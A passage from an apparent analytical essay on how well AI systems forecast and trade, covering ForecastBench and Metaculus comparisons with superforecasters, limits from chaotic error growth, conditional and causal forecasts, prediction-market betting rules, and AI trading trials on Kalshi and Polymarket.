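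Good Judgment also pointed out that these superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Sotala cites results from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters known, in which teams beat similarly trained individuals by between 0.01 and 0.05 Brier points on the scale used here. Cassi's lead on market questions is only 0.005. But part of a team's advantage comes from combining several views, which a median of 39 forecasts already does. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing a single model with a crowd's median was unfair to the model. In the 2026 comparison, both sides combine several forecasts, since Cassi's system uses several models.

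FRI announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 standard. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the main flaw if people again forecast alone. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions proposed by public and private decision-makers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark's yes-or-no questions differ from most of the company's client work, where leaders need a range of probabilities and the reasons behind them.

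### Beating the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is about models copying market prices. FRI had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. ForecastBench includes the price from ten days before the deadline with each market question, and the superforecasters had these prices too. One of them wrote that the market price of 36 per cent seemed about right.

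Dominus tested whether any entrant beat the market. Of the 527 entrants with enough completed questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard regardless of their score. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out Cassi's system for its high score on much the same data, and the highest score among hundreds of entrants is probably partly due to luck.

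The test is also strict, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that entrants saw (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). An entrant that copied the older price could therefore lose to the market. But even in a fairer comparison, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

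Language models forecast much better when they see that price. FRI runs its own baseline models with and without it. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. An AI system can evidently match the best people while adding very little to the market price, and only what it adds could give it an advantage over a rival who sees the same price.

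Good Judgment also describes a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent and the market put it at a little over 90. One such success is weak evidence, because even if the market's figure had been exactly right, a forecaster who claimed certainty would have scored better more than nine times in ten.

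### Contests with current human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or *bots*. Both teams answer the same new questions, so this comparison does not depend on a human standard from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the Pros, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

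| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94 per cent of the time. In July, Good Judgment supported its case by citing Metaculus's statement that the Pros led every comparison "by a large margin". The comparisons available then were from 2024 and 2025, and the two published since do not support that statement. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished above every bot in summer 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

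On 5 September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place among the hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, Hindustan Times reports. Its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earn the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest. This rewards constant updating, which is much easier for software than for people with limited time.

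The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and forecasts in the Cup reach only about four months ahead. The results also cover a single season, so one bot could have ranked above several equally accurate rivals by luck.

### Research and judgement

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in Telling the Future (2026) that AI systems succeed at forecasting more through speed and breadth of research than through judgement. He thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

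Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a similar system from the company FutureSearch. Alexander asked it whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent.

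*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, has some evidence on how much looking up information helps AI forecasts. In one live test, removing a system's access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. In a survey of 39 bot makers, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (correlation 0.42). The baseline models on ForecastBench had no access to news, and without the market price they did barely better than a coin toss.

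The harness matters even when the language model stays the same. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots built on GPT-5 beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which the synthesis equates with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Choosing the five best bots after the tournament exaggerates the effect, because some of them were probably lucky. In earlier seasons, the choice of language model mattered more than anything else, and simple bots using the newest models reached the top five. A bot can also win without elaborate engineering. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

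These harnesses improve model quality by choosing what to look up, which is a kind of steering. A system with no better judgement than a person can also forecast better simply because it reads more in the same time.

Reading widely helps forecasters least where the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. One failure it cites is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for present circumstances. On AI, that method may have done worse than reasoning from general trends. Some experts attribute the misses to a single piece of bad luck rather than a flaw in the method, because all these questions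 depend on the same underlying progress.

### How growing errors limit a forecast

In some systems, a small error about the present state doubles at regular intervals. If the error is e at the start and doubles every T days, then after t days it is e × 2^(t/T). Suppose a forecast stops being useful once the error reaches E. Its useful range in days is then

T × log₂(E / e)

Measuring ten times more accurately cuts e to a tenth and extends the forecast by T × log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If the error doubles every two days, that is about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so a hundredfold improvement adds 13.3 days and a thousandfold improvement adds 19.9.

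*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, gives the weather as the classic example of a chaotic system. According to the paper, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place do better. Hindustan Times reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. A more intelligent forecaster can reduce the initial error but cannot change how long that error takes to double, which is a property of the atmosphere. It also cannot reduce the initial error to zero, because physics limits how precisely anyone can measure.

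Some facts about a chaotic system, such as its long-run averages, remain predictable far ahead. An agent can also reduce how much it needs to predict. One reader replied to Heninger and Johnson using the pair's own example of pinball, in which a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it instead of forecasting its whole path. If errors double every two days, an agent that measures and corrects once a day lets them grow by only 41 per cent between corrections. A strict limit on forecasting can therefore leave plenty of room for an advantage in steering if the agent can keep intervening.

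### Whether people are already near the limit

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon lengthens. A rule of thumb gets close to the right answer on some easy questions, and even sophisticated forecasters can do no better than a rough average on very distant ones, so skill makes the most difference in between. They therefore expect AI to excel at work that somebody can evaluate when it is finished, such as engineering. They expect a much smaller edge, if any, in leading a company or country over many years, especially against people who have AI tools.

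Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, although the company heads earned about three times as much. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the very top of the scale. But scores also rose with company size, starting from an average of 5.8 for the heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees, which fits the opposite view. Differences among people may also be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

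Sotala replies to arguments of this type that he doubts people are anywhere near the limits of prediction. His preprint cites the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead, even though some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their predictions. He also points out that the limit depends on the available tools. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and other subjects that now seem unpredictable could become more predictable in the same way.

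Hindustan Times gives a different figure, which it attributes to a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. It reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This is compatible with the 100-day figure, because forecasts normally improve as an event approaches, so a person who does as well at 300 days as others do at 60 will also do better than others do at 100. The two figures also seem to measure slightly different things. The 100-day figure, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, concerns accuracy over all four years of the tournament. The 60-day figure concerns one part of accuracy, the ability to distinguish events that will happen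 from those that won't. For the same level of performance, superforecasters could look more than three times as far ahead as regular forecasters on the broader measure and about five times as far on the narrower one.

An improvement can therefore extend a forecast by months when errors grow slowly. If errors on some political question doubled every 100 days, a forecaster who started with a quarter of the usual error could forecast 200 days further ahead with the same accuracy, though political uncertainty need not grow so regularly. Some of the superforecasters' extra range may have come from teamwork, because the tournament put them in elite teams.

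The superforecasters' record is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit, but much weaker evidence about the superforecasters themselves, who could be close to it. In 2026 AI systems that can do far more research than people matched the best human forecasters without clearly beating them. That would happen if both were near a limit, but also if AI systems were about to overtake people and keep improving. A few more seasons of Metaculus's comparison should help to distinguish these possibilities for questions that resolve within months. There is hardly any evidence about forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage there, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

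### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The 2026 results do not refute this prediction. On ForecastBench, AI systems roughly matched superforecasters who worked mostly alone, and Metaculus's Pros finished very slightly ahead of the bots. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, but it was not competing against a trained team. These contests also mix geopolitics with subjects such as share prices and disease outbreaks, so AI systems could be ahead or behind on elections and wars while being level overall.

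But one reason for believing the prediction no longer holds, because the bots have nearly caught up with the Pros. They trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by less than one by summer 2026. For the prediction to come true, AI progress in forecasting would now have to slow sharply at about the level of the best people, which would be natural only if those people already forecast nearly as well as anyone can. People are also improving with the help of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. A trained team with current tools would therefore be a stronger opponent than the one in ForecastBench's 2024 data.

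Whether a lead is "meaningful" depends on how the forecasts are used. A minister would probably make the same decision whether the forecast was 62 or 64 per cent, but a trader might profit from the difference. Some forecasting companies already report trading gains.

### Forecasts that depend on a choice

All these contests test predictions of what will happen, but choosing well requires knowing what would happen under each available action, the quantity P(o | a) from the start of this account. An ordinary forecast already includes a guess about what the decision-maker will do, so it is little help in deciding. De Neufville writes in Telling the Future that people making decisions need to explore many alternatives and understand what would make an outcome more or less likely. High scores on ForecastBench are therefore evidence of model quality only in the narrowest sense.

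A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with people at FRI, reports that FRI tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. The FRI experts expected gradual improvement, and in 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters. They also said that a forecasting system asked to adopt the view that AI will progress very fast raises all its estimates about AI without really working out what else would follow.

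Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a town sometimes lays sandbags along its river. Over 100 weeks, the river is high in 20 and low in 80, and it floods the town only when it is high. The floods then occur as follows:

| | Weeks with sandbags | Weeks without sandbags |
|---|---|---|
| River high | 6 floods in 15 weeks | 3 floods in 5 weeks |
| River low | 0 floods in 5 weeks | 0 floods in 75 weeks |
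| All weeks | 6 floods in 20 weeks (30%) | 3 floods in 80 weeks (4%) |

A forecaster who knows this record but not the river's current height would correctly put the chance of a flood at 30 per cent if the town lays sandbags next week and 4 per cent if it does not. A council that compared these two numbers would never lay sandbags, even though sandbags reduce the risk from 60 to 40 per cent whenever the river is high. The comparison misleads because the town mostly lays sandbags when a flood is already likely.

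A *causal forecast* estimates the effect of changing only the sandbags, with the river as high as it would otherwise be. The river is high in a fifth of all weeks, so the chance of a flood in an average week is 0.2 × 40 = 8 per cent if the town always lays sandbags and 0.2 × 60 = 12 per cent if it never does. The experts at FRI suggested combining many conditional forecasts in this way to build causal ones. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask people for a forecast for each one, but asking an AI system would only cost more. The method works only if the list of factors includes everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, as the height of the river does here. At least one company already does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

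Such a study is hard because real history happens only once. To get around this, FRI is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can save a game, ask an AI system for its forecasts, and play on from the same point many times to see how often each outcome occurs. For a causal question, the researcher changes one thing in the saved game, such as whether a city has a wall, and again plays on many times. The difference between the two sets of outcomes is the effect of the wall. Civilization is much easier to forecast than the real world, but the comparison can still be useful if accuracy drops by a similar amount from ordinary to causal questions in both. The drop might differ, because an AI system can learn the game's fixed rules in advance, and a government choosing a policy has no equivalent set of rules.

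## Turning accurate forecasts into trading profit

Betting is one of the few decisions for which an ordinary forecast is enough. Someone who only bets on a flood doesn't affect whether it happens, so they just need its probability, whereas the town council needed to know how sandbags would change that probability. If accuracy alone brings an advantage anywhere, it should do so in a market for bets on future events.

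### What a contract pays

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade *contracts* on events. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a "no" contract does the opposite. Before fees, the expected profit on a "yes" contract is the event's true probability minus the price, so a trader who pays $0.70 when the chance is 80 per cent gains 10 cents on average. The price also serves as a forecast, because a buyer who put the chance at 70 per cent would expect to break even at $0.70.

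A trader can therefore be exactly right and earn nothing on average, as when she knows the chance is 70 per cent and the contract already costs 70 cents. She can also profit from a forecast that is less accurate than the price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.90. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but a trader who follows it buys "yes" and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

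The price works like the fruit grower's threshold, except that other traders keep moving it, usually closer to the truth.

Traders also have to pay exchange fees, and at any given moment the price to buy a contract is higher than the price to sell it. This gap, called the *spread*, is often 2 to 5 cents, according to *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A trader who knows that a contract is mispriced by one cent therefore usually cannot profit from it.

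### How much to bet

A trader who has found a mispriced contract still has to decide how much to stake. The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of her money that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a "yes" contract with price q and a forecast p above it, the share is

(p − q) / (1 − q)

The rule assumes that the forecast is exactly right. Suppose a trader keeps finding contracts at $0.90 on events with a 95 per cent chance. If she knows the true chance, she should bet 0.05/0.10, or half her money, each time under the rule. In a typical run of twenty bets, she wins 19 and loses one, and her money grows by 40 per cent.

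Now suppose she puts the chance at 99 per cent. Her forecast is still closer to the truth than the price is (it is off by four points and the price by five), but under the rule she bets 90 per cent of her money. The same 19 wins and one loss leave her with 61 per cent of what she started with. Every bet had a positive expected profit, but she lost money because she bet too much. Traders often guard against this by staking only a fraction, such as a quarter, of the amount the rule gives.

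### A better forecast that loses on average

With a single yes-or-no contract, a forecast closer to the truth than the price at least picks the right side. With three possible outcomes, the Kelly rule can have a negative expected profit even when the forecast beats the price. Gu and colleagues give this example, in which a minus sign means betting against an outcome by buying "no":

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
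|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Contracts under the Kelly rule, per $1 staked | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contracts at twice the difference between forecast and price | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.12 |

The squared gaps from the truth add up to 0.92 for the forecast and 0.98 for the price, so the forecast has the better expected Brier score. With several outcomes, the Kelly rule divides each dollar staked in proportion to the forecast, with 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C. A "yes" contract on A loses 70 cents on average, one on C gains 70 cents, and one on B breaks even. The trader holds 0.4 more contracts on A than on C, so she loses an average of 0.4 × $0.70 = $0.28 per dollar staked.

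Betting twice the difference between forecast and price does better. The bets against A gain $0.224 on average and those against C lose $0.084, for a total gain of $0.14 on an outlay of about $0.22. This rule bets more against A than against C because the forecast is 0.16 below the price of A and only 0.06 below the price of C. The Kelly rule bets more against C because it uses the ratio of forecast to price, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for C.

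The forecast in this example is terrible, since it gives a 4 per cent chance to an outcome whose true probability is 80 per cent. It looks good only because the price is even less accurate. A trader who knew the true probabilities would make money on average under either rule.

### Three parts of a profit

Gu and colleagues prove a general result about their betting rule. For bets of twice the difference, write p for the forecast, q for the price and t for the true probability of each outcome. The expected profit is

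[Σ(qᵢ − tᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − tᵢ)²] + Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² − L

The term in square brackets measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price. The next term measures how much the forecast disagrees with the price, regardless of which is right. In the example, the two terms are 0.062 and 0.078, which add up to the gain of 0.14.

The last part, L, is the *liquidity loss*. A large order uses up the cheapest offers and then takes more expensive ones, so the trader pays more than the price she first saw. The theorem guarantees a positive expected profit whenever the forecast is more accurate than the price, as long as L is no larger than the disagreement part. Every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts has a matching betting rule with the same guarantee. For the logarithmic rule, the bets are proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the price. Gu and colleagues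 also prove that with any essentially different betting rule, there is some case where a better forecast loses money on average.

This guarantee covers only the sign of the expected profit, not its size or variability, or whether a trader could run out of money first. It also requires a forecast that beats the price, which a trader can check only by looking back over many past events.

The disagreement part is never negative, so a trader can profit without being more accurate than the market, as with the forecast of 0.90. Trading profits are therefore weaker evidence of good forecasting than they seem. In an older kind of prediction market, where a formula sets the price, the liquidity loss exactly cancels the disagreement part, so the expected profit equals the accuracy lead. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, and expected profit there can differ widely from the accuracy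 lead.

### Betting on AI forecasts

To test their rule, Gu and colleagues simulated bets based on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI systems, some of which used the same language model with different instructions. They used the prices available when each forecast was made and assumed the bets would not move those prices. The table breaks down the returns for six systems, as percentages of the money staked. Letters mark different instructions.

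| | Accuracy lead | Disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 systems were significantly more accurate than the price, and all five made money, returning 26 to 39 per cent. Of the other thirteen, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a gain statistically distinguishable from zero. This favours model quality as an explanation, since accuracy relative to the price separated the systems that made money from nearly all of those that did not.

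The betting rule also mattered a great deal. With the same forecasts, betting the same amount on every contract would have returned only 2 to 9 per cent for the five most accurate systems. Gu and colleagues also constructed four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores, which differed in how far their forecasts were from the market price and how often they were right when they disagreed with it. When all four were less accurate than the market by the same amount, one lost 30 per cent and another lost 77 per cent under the same betting rule.

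Betting by the Kelly rule lost nearly everything on Gemini 3.1 Pro (B)'s forecasts and returned about 1,250 per cent on Sol's, with a very large margin of error. These extreme results may partly come from how Gu and colleagues applied the rule. Their printed formula always divides by 1 − q, where q is the contract's price, but the formula for a bet against an event should divide by q. For a contract priced at 0.98 with a forecast of 0.22, the correct stake is 78 per cent of the trader's money. The printed formula gives a stake of 38 times the trader's money, which was possible because they allowed borrowing. If their code follows the formula literally, the test makes Kelly betting look worse than it is.

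The larger problem with these simulations is that they leave out liquidity losses. To test the rule in real trading, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it updated its forecasts and placed orders. Of its 396 orders, 236 went through, and it paid $26 in fees. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80 per cent.

Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24 per cent, so a few lucky contracts may account for much of the total gain. The trial ran one agent for one month and did not compare its betting rule with another. A $200 account hardly moves prices, so the trial tested fees and spreads much better than it tested large orders. Gu and colleagues present it as a check that the method can work at all. One of the five researchers is from Kalshi Research, which has an interest in showing that people can make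 money on the exchange.

Two of the reported trades show what kind of knowledge was profitable. One contract asked whether the US president would sign any executive order between 19 and 25 April. He had signed a much-discussed order on 18 April, a day too early to count. Other traders still put the chance at about 66 per cent, while the agent put it at 31 per cent and bought "no". The president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23. In a trade from late March, an agent noticed that the next official figure for US oil reserves would cover a date too early to reflect a sale the government had announced. In both cases, the agent's forecast was more accurate because it had read the contract's rules closely.

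### Accurate forecasters that lost money

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used the Prophet Arena benchmark to compare 23 language models with Kalshi prices on 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184, compared with the market's 0.187. But a trader who followed its forecasts would have got back only 94 cents for each dollar staked, and no other model returned more.

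The accuracy lead of 0.003 was well within the margin of error, so GPT-5 was not shown to be more accurate. The betting rule was also crude. It staked $1 on every contract, choosing whichever side the forecast favoured relative to its price, even if forecast and price were almost equal. That makes errors about unlikely events expensive. Suppose a contract costs $0.05, the true chance is 4 per cent and the forecast is 6 per cent. The rule buys "yes" and loses 20 cents on average. If the price is $0.50, the true chance 49 per cent and the forecast 51 per cent, it loses only 2 cents on average, although the Brier score treats the two forecasting errors as equal.

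Yang and colleagues also found that several models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but market prices reflected late news faster and became more accurate than the models as the outcome approached. An accurate forecast can lose its value within hours if the trader does not act on it.

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues had six leading models each trade with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they decided for themselves what to buy, when to sell and how much to stake, up to 15 per cent of their account on one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0 per cent for GLM-4.7 to 30.8 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

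Weak forecasts would also have led to these losses, so the losses do not show that good forecasts were wasted. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose first trade on a market was more often right tended to finish with more money. This again supports a role for accuracy, though the study covered only six models. The amount of research a model did had no clear connection with its returns. The models also differed in how well they chose when to add to a position. Some won more than 80 per cent of the bets they had increased, while others won fewer than 40 per cent.

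The models' returns differed greatly between exchanges. In the last four weeks they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts instead of choosing from a fixed list. They lost 1.1 per cent there on average, compared with 22.6 per cent on Kalshi in the same period. But they traded much less on Polymarket, and the best return among the six was zero, from a model that made no trades.

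*The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model becoming more accurate but less profitable. The researchers trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Training made the model more accurate, but in simulated trading it earned less than it had before training. *Beyond Forecasting*, the paper behind Raven-Agent, gives the most accurate version's return as −14.8 per cent.

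Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves 1 per cent and wrong on one day when it moves 15 per cent is 90 per cent accurate but loses money. A defender of model quality can fairly answer that this model improved at the wrong prediction, because it got better at choosing among three possible answers while profit depended on how far the price would move. The result therefore shows the harm from errors about facts that matter to the decision more than it shows a failure of accurate models.

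Training on a more suitable target can have the opposite effect. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a fairly small language model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. The model matched or beat larger models such as OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities became more reliable. The paper estimated that the model's bets would have returned over 10 per cent on Polymarket, although this too was a simulation.

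### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the forecasts fixed and changed only the trading rule. Their system, Raven-Agent, had recorded its forecasts and the market prices while trading on Polymarket. They replayed these decisions under five rules. The first bets $10 whenever the forecast is above the contract's price. The second makes the same trades but stakes more when the gap is larger. The third skips gaps of five percentage points or less.

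The last two rules use Raven-Agent's filters, which reject trades when prices are out of date, confidence is low, few people are trading, or too much money already depends on the same event. One rule stakes $10 per trade, and the other stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, within limits.

| | Trades | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every favourable gap | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7 to +3.2% |
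| Stake proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8 to −29.2% |
| $10 on gaps above five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1 to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6 to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter Kelly | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8 to +30.0% |

With identical forecasts, one rule lost more than half the money staked and another made a profit, which is strong evidence that forecasts alone don't determine returns. The evidence that Raven-Agent's rule is a good one is much weaker, because the only profitable result comes from 42 trades, some of them still open and valued at current prices. The intervals are also calculated as if the trades were independent, but several were bets on related questions, such as whether oil would reach $100, and could all lose together. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the intervals suggest.

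The forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 per cent every time would have scored. This is partly because Raven-Agent chose trades where it disagreed with the market, and a forecaster's largest disagreements with the market include many of its worst mistakes. It also staked more on larger gaps, which put the most money on those mistakes. This rule resembles the one Gu and colleagues recommend, and its heavy loss is consistent with their theorem, which gives no guarantee for a forecaster who cannot beat the market price.

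Wang and colleagues ran a larger replay that added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system. With $10 on each of the 132 trades, the return was 5.9 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.5 per cent to a gain of 16.1 per cent. They did not test the quarter-Kelly stakes in this replay, although those stakes had produced the profit in the smaller one.

### What forecasting firms claim to earn

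Some forecasting companies report far larger gains. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the founder of Preseen claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent, with similar results on Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander heard these figures from people at the companies and says he believes them. His trust is some evidence, but it does not replace an independent check of the accounts, and both companies benefit if customers think their forecasts make money.

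The number of people who tried also matters, because those who lost their $35 have little reason to tell anyone. Still, luck alone probably doesn't explain Preseen's result, if the figures are right and nobody added money along the way. The money grew about 57,000-fold, and a trader with no edge who makes fair bets has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of that, whatever her strategy. Tens of thousands of people would have to try for one to be expected to succeed.

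The same reasoning makes a gain of 25 per cent much less impressive. A trader with no edge can have up to an 80 per cent chance of finishing 25 per cent ahead if she accepts a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. A short record can also mislead. In Prediction Arena, one version of Grok was 15.5 per cent ahead after less than four weeks but finished 20 per cent behind.

FutureSearch's claim is about a *market-neutral* portfolio, whose value should not depend on whether the stock market rises or falls. A return that market movements do not explain is called *alpha*, and it is hard to establish. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested AI agents on three periods of stock trading and found no run with a significant alpha. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of the agents, which bought the stocks with the best news but too late to profit. A year of results from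 a single run was not enough to distinguish most of the models. FutureSearch may have a better system than these agents, but it would need a long record to prove it.

Tests on past data are an even less reliable guide, because a language model's training data may include what happened next. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites a finding that such trading systems' performance falls by half or more on unseen data.

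A small market limits how much a trader can earn from even a real edge. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs $0.50, the true chance of the event is 60 per cent, and every 1,000 contracts bought push the price up by one cent. A trader who knows the true chance should keep buying until the price reaches $0.60. She gets 10,000 contracts at an average price of $0.55, for an expected profit of $500. More capital would not raise her expected profit, since every further contract would cost more than it is worth.

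Preseen's founder told Alexander that he could not repeat his gain over the next seven months, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Alexander also suggests that much of the advantage came from checking and betting on hundreds of markets a week, each of which might take a person hours. A system could make money that way without forecasting any single event better than a skilled person.

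Rivals reduce the profit faster than they reduce the error in the price. If other traders have already pushed the contract from $0.50 to $0.59, a tenth of the original error remains. The trader can now buy only 1,000 contracts before the price reaches $0.60, at an average gain of half a cent, so she makes $5 instead of $500 from an equally accurate forecast. This matters especially for firms that build on the same few language models. According to the McCombs commentary, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that trading agents built on similar models tend to react to market signals in similar ways. An improvement in a shared model could then make all the firms' forecasts more accurate but reduce each firm's profit.

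## Scientific and technological discovery

A researcher can benefit from a correct prediction even when everyone agrees with it, because she can use it to decide which experiments to skip, whereas a trader profits from a correct prediction only while other traders disagree with it.

### How prediction saves experiments

Suppose that 5 per cent of a laboratory's ideas work, and that it must test an idea to find out whether it works. The laboratory needs 1/0.05 = 20 tests on average to get one success. If a model helps it choose ideas so that 20 per cent of those tested work, it needs 5 tests on average, and with a perfect model it needs 1. The laboratory runs the tests one after another, and each takes two weeks. Building the product and getting it approved takes another 100 weeks.

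| Tested ideas that work | Average tries | Weeks of testing | Weeks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 110 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 102 |

The perfect model makes testing twenty times faster but shortens the whole process by only 27 per cent. The first improvement saves 30 weeks, while going from 20 per cent to perfection saves only 8 more.

Parallel work also reduces the time that prediction saves. If the laboratory tests twenty ideas at once, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. It therefore needs 1.56 rounds on average, which take 3.1 weeks. The average weeks of testing are now:

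| Tested ideas that work | One at a time | Five at once | Twenty at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

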